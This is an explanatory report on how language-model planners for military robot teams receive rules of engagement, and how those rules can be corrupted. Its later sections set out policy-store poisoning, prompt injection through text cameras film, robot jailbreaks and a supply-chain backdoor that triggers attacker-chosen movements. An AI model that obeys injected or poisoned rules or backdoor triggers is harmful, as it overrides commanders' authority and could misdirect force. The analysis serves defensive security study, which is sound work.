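# Security of language-model planners in military robot teams: corrupted policies and rules of engagement

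## What is a language-model planner, and how do rules of engagement reach it?

A language-model planner is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, that turns an operator's order into tasks for a group of robots. Along with the order, it receives written rules on what the robots may do and a status report with each robot's position and current job. It produces a list of tasks, for example one drone to the north gate and one ground vehicle to block the road at the west gate. Researchers have built experimental planners of this kind for military settings. Their written rules include rules of engagement, the orders in which a competent authority states when, where and how its forces may use force. The model receives these rules as ordinary text, so someone who can change the text may be able to change what the robots do without altering the robots, the model or the operator's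 order.

### The robot team and its controllers

Military researchers usually discuss such teams under the name Internet of Battlefield Things. The idea took shape at a planning meeting that the US Army Research Laboratory held in November 2015. In *The Internet of Battle Things*, which summarized the discussion, Kott, Swami and West (2016) described sensors, munitions, weapons, vehicles, robots and devices worn by soldiers sharing a network and planning their actions jointly. They expected such networks to dominate warfare in 20 to 30 years, and they expected the enemy to insert rogue devices and corrupt information passing between machines. Kott (2018), in *Challenges and Characteristics of Intelligent Autonomy for Internet of Battle Things*, added that rules of engagement would change rapidly and that intelligent machines would have to adjust.

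That expectation is much of the reason for using a language model. Conventional command software has its rules built in, so adding a rule requires new code, whereas a model that takes its rules as text needs only the new text.

*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research, divides a robot under language-model control into a planning module, a translation module, an execution module and a feedback loop. If the order is to watch the north gate, the planning module, which is the language model, picks a drone and a destination. Translation software turns that choice into a command that the drone accepts. Conventional controllers, rather than the language model, then work out headings and speeds and run the motors, much as they would for commands from any other source. Sensors report where the drone ended up, and that report becomes part of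 the planner's next input. In this arrangement, the planner's mistakes are choosing the wrong robot or place, or assigning a task that the rules forbid.

### Rules of engagement as orders

The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), a guide written for any country's forces, describes rules of engagement as rules from competent authorities that help define the circumstances and limits within which forces may act. Some countries treat them as guidance and others as lawful commands. The US definition, which the *Operational Law Handbook* (2020) reproduces for military lawyers, is narrower and concerns when forces may start or continue combat with forces they meet.

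Rules of engagement reflect policy and tactics as well as law. A government may forbid something lawful because it fears escalation or wants to influence world opinion, and a commander may hold back a weapon for tactical reasons. Anyone who has to follow the rules therefore can't work them out from the law of armed conflict alone, and must be told them by someone with the authority to issue them.

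In the United States, the Secretary of Defense approves standing rules of engagement, and the current version dates from 2005. According to Just Security, an online forum on security law, orders for a particular theatre derive from these rules. The Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction that contains them makes commanders at all levels responsible for mission rules that comply with those of their seniors. A subordinate who tightens rules that the Secretary has approved must report the change up the chain of command. Cole and colleagues state the general principle that commanders may restrict the rules they receive but cannot authorise their forces to exceed them.

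Changes to the rules are also documented. In the Sanremo procedure, a commander who wants a new rule sends a request with reasons, a higher headquarters authorises or denies it, and the commander then issues an implementing message to the force. Cole and colleagues give the example of a fictional naval operation against smuggling, in which the commander requests one rule on using force against interference and another on entering a neighbour's territorial sea. The superior grants the first and refuses the second because diplomacy is under way. Each message carries a serial number and repeats every rule still in force, so a commander needs only the latest message to have the complete list.

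Systems of rules of engagement differ on what commanders may do when the rules do not mention a measure. Under the convention Cole and colleagues use, commanders must assume that they have no authority for the measure beyond self-defence. US practice is largely the opposite. Some measures need permission from the President, the Secretary or a combatant commander, but otherwise, according to the *Operational Law Handbook*, commanders may generally use any available weapon or tactic, with reasonable force, until a supplemental measure restricts it. A staff officer who has the full list of rules can work with either convention, but a planner that receives a few rules at a time cannot distinguish a restriction missing from its input from one that was never issued.

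Parts of the rules of engagement are also hard to write as rules for machines. US doctrine allows the rules to limit the force used to accomplish a mission, but not a commander's right and obligation to defend the unit. Self-defence requires a hostile act or hostile intent, meaning a threat of imminent force, and US forces judge imminence from all the facts known to them at the time. A planner's rule has to replace that human judgement with something a computer can check.

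*A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, April 2026) lists the thirty rules given to the planner that this section follows, for guarding a simulated checkpoint. Ten are rules of engagement. One of these forbids lethal or violent force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent, and another requires the team to identify unknown vehicles before escalating. Ten are workflow rules, which cover how to organise the work, such as sending a drone to look before committing ground vehicles, keeping at least one robot at each gate, and writing a short report after an incident. The last ten are capability rules, which limit what each machine may be used for. Drones only observe, ground vehicles block roads, and only ground robots may speak a warning.

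In a real force, these rules would be spread across different kinds of document. Cole and colleagues state that rules of engagement do not assign tasks or give tactical instructions, which belong in operation orders, so most of the workflow rules would be issued separately, by someone else. The planner's policy store, the database from which it draws its rules, holds all thirty together. Each has an identifier and a priority, from medium to critical. The published list gives no issuing authority, serial number or effective date, all of which an officer would look for before acting on a changed rule.

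(The rules are also public, which real ones rarely are. States generally classify rules of engagement for actual operations, and the US standing rules are secret in large part. Outside researchers therefore have to test planners on rules written for the purpose.)

### How software chooses three rules out of thirty

A retrieval program picks the stored rules that look most relevant to the order and pastes only those into the planner's prompt, the text that the model receives. This general technique is called retrieval-augmented generation, the "RAG" in the paper's title. It keeps the prompt short, which matters for a small model on a modest computer.

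The usual way to measure relevance is with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If we treat each list as an arrow in space, the cosine similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For arrows of length 1, it is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions.

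Take an order to send every drone to the east gate, and give it the invented embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0). Four stored rules might compare with it like this:

| Rule | Embedding | Similarity to the order |
|---|---|---|
| Do not move every robot without a confirmed threat | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 |
| Keep one robot at each gate | (0.96, 0.28, 0) | 0.94 |
| Robots with low batteries return to base | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.36 |
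| Write a report after each incident | (0.28, 0, 0.96) | 0.22 |

The top score is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96. Top-k retrieval then keeps the k highest-scoring rules and drops the rest. With k = 2, the planner receives the two rules about moving robots and covering gates, but not the other two. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers with no readable individual meaning, but the arithmetic is the same. The calculation does not check who wrote a rule or whether the rule is genuine.

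The April planner keeps three rules per order, and its retriever is cruder than this. Solanki and colleagues call it semantic, but the method they describe adds two measures of surface resemblance. One is fuzzy matching, which scores how closely two strings of text resemble each other and tolerates small differences in wording. The other is Jaccard similarity: the number of words two texts share, divided by the number of different words in both together. (A July follow-up by the same group, Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework*, describes the retriever as embedding-based.)

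A calculation by hand shows the difference. One of the April test orders is to send all assets, meaning robots, to the east gate immediately. The order has eight different words. The stored rule on keeping at least one asset at each gate has eleven, and the two texts share "to", "all" and "gate", so the Jaccard score is 3/16, or about 0.19, the highest in the store. The next two highest scores belong to rules on low batteries and poor communications, each of which shares only "to" and "assets" with the order. A rule against movements that leave gates uncovered is plainly relevant but scores zero, because it contains "gates" and not "gate". The critical rule that an operator's instructions cannot override safety or the rules of engagement also scores zero.

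This count is only an illustration, because the fuzzy-matching half of the score or a filter for common words could reorder the list. Still, the ranking as Solanki and colleagues describe it ignores priority, so critical and medium rules are ranked on wording alone. Only three of the thirty rules enter the planner's prompt each time. Two of the thirty are fallbacks, which tell the planner to keep to defensive monitoring when intent is ambiguous and to pick a safe alternative when an action is unsafe. These also have to rank in the top three to reach the prompt.

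### The east-gate order, step by step

Solanki and colleagues explain their design using the east-gate order, which the operator types in plain language. The retriever scores the thirty rules and, they say, may return the one about keeping a robot at each gate.

A program then fills in a fixed template with the order, each robot's current status, the three retrieved rules and strict instructions on the form of the answer. In the paper's sample prompt, written for a different order, one drone is at the west gate, another is at the north gate, a ground vehicle is at the south gate and a ground robot is at the central checkpoint. If the east-gate order arrived at that moment, obeying it literally would leave the other three gates without a robot. Sending only the checkpoint robot would cover the east gate and keep the others covered.

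The language model returns its proposed plan in a machine-readable format, as a list of robots, each with a command, and a short reason. It must use device names, command templates and map positions already defined in the software, so ordinary software can easily check the plan's form. This check does little to establish whether the plan is wise, since an order to move all four robots to the east gate can be well formed even when it is unwise.

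The judge model, a language model, then checks the plan before execution. It receives the plan with its context and assesses whether the plan follows the rules, covers the gates, uses valid commands and fits the operator's intent. It returns success or failure with an explanation. In this system the judge is the same underlying model as the planner with a different prompt, which saves resources but makes the judge less independent.

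The system sends approved commands over the network to the robots, which acknowledge them and report when they have finished. The judge then compares the new status with the plan, checking, for example, whether the drone reached the north gate. The system stores the updated status so that the next order starts from the team's current state. Events that arrive during a mission wait in a queue. For example, if a low-battery alert comes from the east gate while the team is dealing with a vehicle at the west gate, the system handles the alert only after the team has finished with the vehicle.

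Solanki and colleagues say that with the coverage rule in its prompt, the model avoids sending everything east, whereas without any retrieved rule it might follow the command. They are right that a line of retrieved text can change the plan, even against the operator's explicit order, and this is the central fact for the security of such systems. Their evidence that the rule caused the change is weaker than it looks, because they report no run of the same order with retrieval switched off. The fixed instructions in their sample prompt also include a reminder to maintain gate coverage, so if every order used that template, the template might explain a cautious plan as much as the rule does.

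In this example, a workflow rule overrides the operator's order, even though the policy store's precedence clause protects safety constraints and rules of engagement from an operator's instructions and does not mention workflow rules. A human subordinate given this order might ask whether the commander meant to leave the other gates uncovered. The published design includes no such step for the planner, and whatever text the retriever supplies competes directly with the order. Whoever writes the policy store may therefore have more influence over the plan than the operator does.

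### What the April tests found

Solanki and colleagues ran the tests in RoboDK, a robot simulator, with drones, ground vehicles and robots around a four-gate checkpoint. They used one desktop computer with an eight-core processor, 32 GB of memory and no graphics processor, to imitate a command post that cannot rely on a distant data centre. They compared four small open models, Gemma-2B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, all compressed to about four bits per parameter. Each model received the same ten orders, the ninth of which was the east-gate order. The easy ones were to hold position or move a drone. Harder ones reported unknown vehicles at two gates at once, or a drone lost from the south gate.

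They scored success in two ways. The hybrid score is the judge model's assessment of the whole mission, which allows some differences in the choice of robot or the order of actions. The strict score requires every action to be exactly as specified and every rule to be satisfied.

Gemma-2B, the smallest model, scored 100% on both the hybrid and strict measures, with a mean time of 4.17 seconds from receipt of the order to confirmation that the robots had finished. LLaMA scored 80% on the hybrid measure and 70% on the strict one. Qwen was the slowest, at 6.79 seconds, and the least reliable; it failed every order in the categories for unknown vehicles, multiple events and policy. The fastest model was also the most successful, so these results don't support Solanki and colleagues' conclusion that there is a trade-off between reasoning capacity and speed.

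The 100% success rate is based on only ten orders. Even if those had been a random sample of what operators might ask, ten successes out of ten would be compatible at 95% confidence with a true success rate as low as about 74%. The published percentages fit a split in which the policy category contains exactly one order, so "100% on policy" may mean that a model handled the east-gate order acceptably once. For the hybrid score, each model was in effect grading its own output. Gemma's F1 score, a standard measure of agreement between predicted and actual outcomes that reaches 1 only when they match in every case, was 0.95. That implies at least one mismatch, which is hard to reconcile with a perfect record, and the paper does not explain it.

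The other models' results matter more for security, because some of these models sent several robots to the east gate anyway and left other gates uncovered. Strict scoring counted this as a failure, but the hybrid score could still accept it if the team met its general monitoring aims. So a rule in the store can shape a plan, but doesn't bind it as a limit coded into a controller would. The tests support the claim that a small model on a desktop computer can usually turn simple orders into sensible assignments in a simulator. Solanki and colleagues acknowledge that the tests don't cover sensor noise, radio delays or physical robots.

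The tests also did not include an adversary. All ten orders ran against the rules as written, and the April paper mentions prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the model reads as information) and corruption of the policy store only as possible weaknesses for future work. The planner's design assumed that every rule in the store was legitimate and unaltered, which Solanki and colleagues call a "fundamental trust assumption" in their July paper.

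## How close are such planners to military use?

The public record, most of it American, contains no language-model planner in regular military service as of November 2026. One company has demonstrated such a planner on real vehicles with a live explosive, and the Pentagon is running a $100 million competition for software that does the same job. The equipment the Pentagon says it has delivered this year consists of drones, boats and counter-drone systems.

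### Scout AI's Fury

In February, the startup Scout AI (2026) released a film of its planner, the Fury Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, directing a ground vehicle and several drones in central California. Jacobs describes the mission more fully in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, drawing on Wired's interview with the company's chief executive, Colby Adcock.

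Given a written command, a model with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) planned the mission and delegated parts of it to models of about 10 billion parameters on the ground vehicle and the drones. These smaller models sent commands to the software that drives and flies the machines. The ground vehicle drove to its assigned point and released the drones. They flew to an unarmed truck, and one destroyed it by detonating an explosive charge on impact.

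Fury's main model is at least twelve times the size of the largest one in the April checkpoint tests. The checkpoint planner sends its tasks straight to conventional controllers, whereas Fury has language models on the vehicles too, and Scout AI says that it tasks each vehicle in natural language. Both the main model and the vehicle's model therefore have to interpret a restriction in the commander's order correctly. An order might be to strike a truck only if nobody is near it. If the large model leaves out that condition when it writes the drone's task, the smaller model may never receive it. Scout AI does not describe any other way for the condition to reach the smaller model.

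Fury also reads each vehicle's technical documentation to learn which commands it accepts, then writes instructions in that format. According to New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones*, which relies on company material, this lets one planner direct machines from different manufacturers without replacing their flight or drive software. But it also adds another kind of document that has to be correct for the robots to behave properly.

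Accounts of the human role differ. According to Scout AI's February release, the commander approves Fury's plan before execution and then supervises. Jacobs reports that the system carried out the strike without real-time human intervention. The company's later announcement of a $100 million raise, carried by Intelligence Community News, described the demonstration as "a fully autonomous, end-to-end strike mission". All three accounts can be true if the commander approved a plan and then watched.

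A commander who approves a plan at the start can check whether the rules of engagement permit the target and the weapon, but not whether someone later walks up to the truck. The plan can also change. Scout AI says that once a drone had identified the target vehicle, Fury redirected the other machines and sequenced the next actions itself. The company doesn't say whether a revised plan goes back to the commander.

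### Does Fury follow rules of engagement?

Collin Otis, Scout AI's chief technology officer, said the company designed the software to operate under defined rules of engagement. The company also says its safeguards conform to US military protocols and the Geneva Conventions. The February release adds that Fury enforces "operational authorities" but does not explain the term. No independent test of any of these claims appears to be public.

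The film can't settle the question, because it shows one successful mission against a target the company had set up, and as far as outsiders can tell, nothing in the order conflicted with a rule. A useful test would give Fury both forbidden and permitted orders and count how often it refused each kind. It would also change a rule between missions and check that the planner's behaviour changed with it. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor and former Pentagon official whom Jacobs cites, supports military work on such models as necessary for competition, but says it is hard to verify that they are reliable and secure.

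The closest thing to an outside check is part of a different project, a US Army contract for self-driving vehicles. Scout AI is working under that contract with the firm Edge Case Research, which is to validate the safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe enough to use. That work addresses the Army's safety requirements for autonomy. A vehicle could meet requirements on braking and avoiding people and still accept a task that its rules of engagement prohibit.

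### What the military has bought and what it has received

The Army contract is part of a programme to automate the driving of infantry squad vehicles, which are light troop carriers. Inside Defense's *Army to put together, test out, autonomous ISVs* describes a 16-month effort that includes six months with an Army unit. Scout AI, one of the contractors, says the Army could buy as much as $150 million worth of vehicles. The programme could bring driving software into service, but it doesn't establish that the Army has ordered a planner that reads rules of engagement and assigns tasks to a mixed team.

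Adcock told Wired that Scout AI held four Defense Department contracts and was competing for another on controlling swarms. In its funding announcement, the company valued its first-year contracts at $11 million, which is small by the standards of military procurement. Scout AI estimated that Fury needed at least another year of development before it could be deployed, which means early 2027 at the soonest, counting from the February release.

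Deliveries of unmanned equipment are much further along. ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026) lists what the Pentagon sent during the year to US Central Command, which covers the Middle East: more than 1,300 one-way attack drones, over 100 unmanned boats and submarines, and more than 24,000 systems for defending against drones, which make up well over 90% of the items. The account includes no language-model planner, and an attack drone doesn't need one to fly to a target a human has chosen.

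Swarming itself is immature, whatever software gives the orders. TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* says that public drone displays mostly follow programmed routes under central control. A military swarm has to share information and adapt to losses while an enemy jams its radio links and satellite navigation, and TechRadar judges that this is not yet a dependable battlefield capability.

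The Pentagon nonetheless wants to move quickly. MeriTalk reports that another of its initiatives, Swarm Forge, seeks tested packages of drones, mission software and tactics that operational units could take over within 90 days. The parts of the solicitation that MeriTalk quotes do not specify language models, but buying a planner on that schedule would leave little time for the assurance work required before fielding.

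### The $100 million competition

The Pentagon's most direct attempt to acquire a planner began on 13 January 2026 with a prize challenge run by the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military. Its partners were the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a body under US Special Operations Command. The unit asked for software to translate a commander's intent from voice, text or touch into "machine execution" (*DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge*, 2026). Companies had until 25 January to enter. The organisers would choose competitors before the first round and eliminate any that failed to complete a round. Those that performed well would go straight to contracts for large-scale fielding.

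Press reports usually call this the voice-controlled drone swarm contest. According to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*, the contest was planned as five phases over six months, starting with software development and ending with real-world tests. Later phases include finding and engaging targets. The organisers call these stages "target-related awareness and sharing" and "launch to termination", according to UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, a repost of Bloomberg's reporting.

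Several defence officials told Bloomberg, according to The Decoder, that they were uneasy about putting generative AI into weapons platforms. They wanted to confine it to translating commands, with other software controlling the drones' behaviour. This limit would be meaningful if commands were as simple as UAS Vision's example, in which a commander says "left" and the software produces the matching instruction. Someone could then list the permitted commands in advance and check each translation against the list.

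But the competition requires more than that. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, then director of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, said that commanders should be able to state the effects they want, along with constraints, timing and priorities, in plain language. If a commander orders the east gate covered until dark without specifying a robot, the software that turns the order into commands has to pick one and decide what to do when that robot's battery runs low. If a language model makes those choices, it is planning, even if the contract describes its job as translation. The officials' limit would usefully keep the model away from flight control and weapons, but the model would still read the rules and assign the tasks.

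On 19 November, ten months after the competition's launch, the Pentagon, now officially the Department of War, announced that the orchestrator programme had advanced. It named no winner and said it would release results when the challenge is complete, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*, which covered the same announcement, reports that evaluators tested each entry live and considered whether it reduced the operator's workload and could work with many kinds of vehicle. Neither account lists obedience to rules, or resistance to tampering with them, among the criteria.

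The notice doesn't mention language models either. They are an obvious choice because the orders are in plain language, and the entrants include companies best known for building them. But an entry could in principle use a language model only for speech and conventional planning software for everything else.

### The limits that suppliers set

OpenAI's part in the competition is the clearest example of a narrow role. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reports that OpenAI partnered with two defence companies that the Pentagon had selected. Two unnamed people told Bloomberg that OpenAI's technology would only turn commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or hold targeting authority. DroneDJ (2026) calls this the "mission control" element of a bid led by Applied Intuition, and reports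 that a spokesperson said OpenAI would ensure its tools were used in line with its policies. By contrast, The Decoder reports that Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and xAI were working on the whole project together.

Anthropic proposed a somewhat wider role for its model, Claude. The Decoder's *Anthropic pitched Claude for Pentagon drone swarm competition* reports that Claude would have translated spoken orders and coordinated the drones, without autonomous targeting or weapons decisions. Humans could have monitored the system and shut it down. The Pentagon did not select the bid. Google won a place in the competition but withdrew on 11 February. Its official reason was a lack of resources, but Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites records of an internal ethics review before the withdrawal.

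The customer partly determines how long such limits last. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon insisted that it could use commercial AI in any way US law allows, regardless of the supplier's guidelines. UAS Vision's repost also describes a reported agreement under which Google would supply AI for "any lawful government purpose" and have no veto over lawful operational decisions.

Limiting a supplier's model to converting orders into instructions would do little to protect the planner's rules, even if the limit holds. If someone has put a false rule in the model's prompt, the model may convert an order wrongly, and the separate software that flies the drones then receives the wrong instruction as if the commander had given it. Keeping the model away from the weapons reduces the damage it can do directly, but the other components still need some way to tell whether an instruction is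 within the commander's authority.

### The Air Force's request for base-security swarms

In September 2026 the US Air Force asked small companies for drone swarms that could travel on cargo planes and then guard the bases where the planes land. This looks like the checkpoint problem at a larger scale. But Defense News (2026), in a detailed account of the request, mentions only "artificial intelligence" software, not language models, orders in plain language or written rules for the software to read.

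Conventional swarm software could do the tasks described without a language model. The drones must switch from launch in the air to a coordinated flight pattern, follow a monitoring route around a perimeter and watch it with ordinary and thermal cameras. The Air Force also wants the swarm to "defend" the perimeter, but Defense News does not report who would authorise force or how that authorisation would reach the drones. The request is therefore evidence of demand for robot teams that guard fixed sites. The success rates of Solanki and colleagues' planner don't predict how these drones would perform, and the drones may not share a weakness found in its policy store.

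The Air Force asks for encrypted military communications instead of readily available data links. Encryption makes it much harder for an enemy to read or alter orders in transit. However, if a planner has already accepted a false rule, the encrypted link will still deliver the resulting orders.

### Where do the rules live?

None of these public accounts explains how a system stores its rules of engagement, who may change them or how it checks that a change is genuine. This is partly because companies have good reasons to keep their security designs secret. Scout AI and the competitors may have strong protections that they don't discuss.

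The omission still makes it hard to know which research applies. Fury's rules could be text in the large model's prompt, where they would be as exposed to tampering as the checkpoint planner's. Scout AI could instead have trained the rules into the model, which would make them harder to tamper with in the field but also harder to update when headquarters issues a new one. Or conventional software could check each command against coded limits, which would hold even if the model misread its instructions, provided that nobody had altered the limits. "Enforces operational authorities" could describe any of these designs, and a real product might combine them.

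Updating the rules of engagement is a further problem for planners that spread models across vehicles. Scout AI says that Fury can work with degraded communications, but it has not said what a drone would do if headquarters withdrew permission to strike while the drone was out of contact. The drone might continue under the old rule, or it might be designed to hold fire until the link returns.

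## Who could corrupt the rules, and where?

In a real force, the people able to write to a planner's policy store might include staff officers, contractors, software suppliers and allied headquarters, as well as an enemy who has broken into the network. People without that access can still put text in front of the planner, for example by painting words on a wall that a drone will film. A threat model describes what a system has to protect, who might attack it and what access each attacker starts with. Published threat models cover only parts of this problem. The July paper by Solanki and colleagues describes its attacker in a single paragraph, and a much more detailed analysis of one robot leaves out robot teams and privileged insiders.

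### What needs protecting

The first priority is to protect the integrity of the rules, so that the planner receives what the competent authority issued and nothing else. Their availability matters almost as much, because a restriction that never reaches the prompt has no effect. In the checkpoint planner, a false rule that takes one of the three places in the prompt harms both, because it also pushes out a genuine rule.

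The operator's authority also needs protection. An operator who orders a drone to the north gate should get either a drone there or a refusal with a reason, rather than a plan that someone else's text has redirected. If something goes wrong, investigators need a record of which rules were in the prompt at that moment, who wrote them and what the model returned. Without that record, they can't tell whether the cause was a false rule, a bad order or a mistake by the model, and the commander can't know whether the next mission is safe to run.

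Secrecy also matters, because an enemy who reads the rules learns what the force will not do. But copying the rules does not by itself change how the robots behave.

### Attackers and their access

An insider, such as a staff officer who drafts rules or an administrator who maintains the database, may not need to break in, because they already have the permission an outsider would have to steal. A supplier may provide the planner's model, the embedding model or the database software, and a fault planted there is delivered with the product. A coalition partner may contribute rules for a joint operation or help train a shared model. A remote intruder must first take over an account or a server, and can then do whatever that account allows. Someone who can only leave text where the robots or their software will read it, such as on a sign, is in the weakest position. They need no password, but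 can't control whether a robot passes by or what the operator has ordered at the time.

Huang and colleagues sort attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the model's weights. A grey-box attacker knows part of it, such as which model plans the tasks, but can't reach the motor controllers or hardware safety filters. A black-box attacker can only speak or type to the robot. Huang and colleagues consider the grey-box case both realistic and dangerous, whereas white-box access usually implies a malicious insider or a complete leak.

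In the July paper, the attacker can add rules to the policy store and knows both the embedding model and the store's three categories of rule. The attacker cannot alter existing rules, intercept the operator's orders or access the planner's weights. Solanki and colleagues call this a white-box attacker, although in the survey's terms it is closer to grey-box. They say an attacker could realistically gain write access through compromised synchronisation, untrusted operators or the supply chain, but they assume this access and do not test how hard it would be to get.

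Their assumption that an attacker cannot alter existing rules also seems to favor the defender. An intruder who controls the server that distributes rules could probably delete a genuine restriction, leaving no suspicious entry to find.

### From headquarters to the robots

Suppose a commander decides that the checkpoint's drones must stay west of a nearby river because the far bank belongs to a neutral country. A staff officer drafts the rule, and everyone who later handles it trusts that the officer understood the commander and knows the area. If the officer writes "the river" and the area has two rivers, drones may fly over foreign territory even though every later safeguard works.

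The commander then approves the text. The force assumes that whoever approves it has the authority to do so and has read it properly. Commanders can't exceed the rules they receive, so the superior headquarters should notice an unauthorised permission if it receives a copy. If it doesn't, the planner may treat a local officer's permission as if the whole chain of command had agreed to it.

Next, somebody has to convert the approved message into an entry for the policy store. Solanki and colleagues start with rules already in that form, so their experiments don't cover this step. Errors may be easiest to miss here, because the commander has approved one text and the planner will read another. For example, if the original order allows drones to cross the river to find a drowning soldier, someone shortening the rule could leave out that exception.

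A force might use software to shorten its rules of engagement. In *Exploring Potential Prompt Injection Attacks in Federated Military LLMs and Their Mitigation*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) propose a similar process for an alliance's security policy, in which language models turn experts' priorities into formal guidelines and human experts review the drafts. A force that automated the conversion of its rules would need the same review.

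Headquarters now sends the entry to each command post. The receiving software relies on the update being genuine, complete and the latest one. An enemy who can jam the radio but not forge messages may still exploit this step, because the planner keeps using the old rules if the restriction doesn't arrive. Serial numbers like those in the Sanremo procedure would reveal the gap when the next message arrived, but the checkpoint's rules have none.

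The stored rules are secure only if unauthorised accounts cannot write to the database. The checkpoint design makes this harder than necessary, because Solanki and colleagues keep the rules in the same knowledge base as the robots' positions and battery levels, which the system updates after missions. Some software that handles reports from the robots must therefore have permission to write there. If that permission extends to the rules, a person who captures one robot and sends false reports from it might be able to change the rules for the whole team. Separate permissions would prevent this, but the two papers do not discuss them.

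The retriever treats the rules most similar to an order as the ones that matter. An order to look for a vehicle beyond the east gate doesn't mention the river, so the river restriction may rank below several rules about gates and never reach the prompt. A false rule that resembles the orders can get into the prompt the same way, and in the July tests a single false rule reached the planner's prompt on 17 of 20 orders.

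Finally, the force trusts the model to treat the retrieved rule as binding and everything else in the prompt as information, although both arrive as text. If the model follows the order over the rule, or mistakes a sentence in a status report for a new rule, the drone crosses the river. The judge model, which is not fully independent of the planner, may not flag the violation.

Some designs do not store their rules of engagement. In *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026), a "rule of engagement" is a role, such as defending a perimeter or neutralising the target, that a language model assigns to each pursuing robot at every planning cycle. The model weighs how many robots are available against how urgent the threat is. An attacker has no stored rule to corrupt, but can try to make the threat look more urgent. A conventional filter still limits the resulting commands. Because the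 model picks the roles itself, there is no signed original to compare them with. The paper does not claim to represent real deployments.

The routes through the policy store, and those that bypass it, differ in how long the corruption lasts and in who is well placed to see it:

| Entry point | Access needed | Persistence | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting or approval | Authority over the rules, or the account of someone who has it | Until a new order replaces the rule | The superior headquarters or a legal adviser |
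| Conversion | The job of writing database entries, or control of the software that does it | Until someone compares the entry with the approved order | The officer who drafted the rule |
| Synchronisation | Control of the server or link that carries updates; a jammer can block one | Until the next complete update | Headquarters, by comparing copies |
| Policy store | Permission to write to the database | Across missions, until someone removes the entry | The database administrator |
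| Model or add-on from outside | A role in training it | As long as the force uses it | Testers, if a test happens to set off the hidden behaviour |
| Operator's console | A login, or an operator who unknowingly passes on hostile text | One order, unless the system saves it | The operator or a supervisor |
| Signs, images and reports | A place where cameras or message feeds will pick up text | One planning cycle, unless the system saves it | Someone watching the camera feeds |
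| Outside services, such as maps | Control of the service | As long as the planner consults it | Possibly nobody at the command post |
| Radio link to the robots | A transmitter in range and a way past any encryption | One command or status report at a time | The operator, if the robots' reports are still genuine |

The corruptions that last longest generally require the most access. The exception is in systems that save what they read, where a message that would otherwise affect only one order can affect many. Operators are a limited safeguard, because an operator who sees the order and the resulting plan, but not the three retrieved rules, is unlikely to notice that one of the rules is false.

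### Four attacks with the same symptom

If the drone guarding the west gate flies off mid-mission, the cause could be policy poisoning, which means someone has put a false rule in the store. In that case, the operator gave a proper order and the model followed the text it received. Other orders remain at risk until someone finds and deletes the rule.

Prompt injection would look much the same at the gate as a corrupted policy. The attacker hides an instruction in information the planner receives, such as lettering on a truck that the drone photographs. The policy store may be intact. Discarding the photograph and its description ends the attack, unless the system has saved a copy of either.

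In a jailbreak, the person giving the orders uses prompts to make the model violate its limits. Huang and colleagues point out that this is harder with a robot than with a chatbot, because the attacker needs a plan made of valid commands that the robot can carry out. Many chatbot jailbreaks fail on robots because the resulting plans contain logical errors or call functions that don't exist. This protection is fairly weak because researchers have since developed jailbreaks specifically for robots.

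A backdoor is a hidden response that someone has trained into the model. The model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input, and the trigger can work even when the rules, the order and the camera images are all genuine. The reliable repair is to replace the model.

### Backdoors from a supplier

Xie and Wei-Kocsis (2026), in *From Prompt to Physical Action*, tested a supply-chain attack on a small robot car and in a simulator. Developers routinely download add-ons to adapt an open model to a new job. In the paper's scenario, a supplier distributes a compromised add-on, and the buyer unknowingly installs it. The tests used four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to turn typed instructions into movement commands.

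When the trigger phrase appeared and the user had asked for a different movement, the car made the attacker's chosen turn about 83% of the time, averaged across the models. The models followed ordinary instructions correctly more than 93% of the time, compared with nearly 100% before the tampering, and still responded in under a second. A buyer who tested only ordinary instructions would see, at worst, a slight loss of accuracy. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help much, because the hidden behaviour appears only when a test contains the trigger.

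In a second version of the backdoor, the tampering changed the model's description of the movement, but the car still mostly went where the user wanted. Testers therefore need to examine the final commands, which can differ from the model's intermediate text.

Xie and Wei-Kocsis also added a second language model, which checked each command against the user's instruction and blocked any that conflicted with it. This cut the success rate to about 20% but raised the response time to 8 or 9 seconds, about twice the time the fastest checkpoint planner took for an entire order.

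The check would probably do worse with a robot team. If a user tells a car to go forward, only one movement is right, and any other is suspicious. An order to guard four gates has many acceptable plans, so sabotage is easier to mistake for a poor choice. The 83% result is evidence that such a backdoor can affect how a machine moves. Because the experiment included no written rules and no team, it is only weak evidence of how often a backdoor would make a planner break its rules of engagement.

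### Allies

Allies that want to train a model together without showing each other their secrets can use federated learning. Each country trains a copy of the model on its own documents and sends only the changes to the weights to a server, which combines them into a new shared model.

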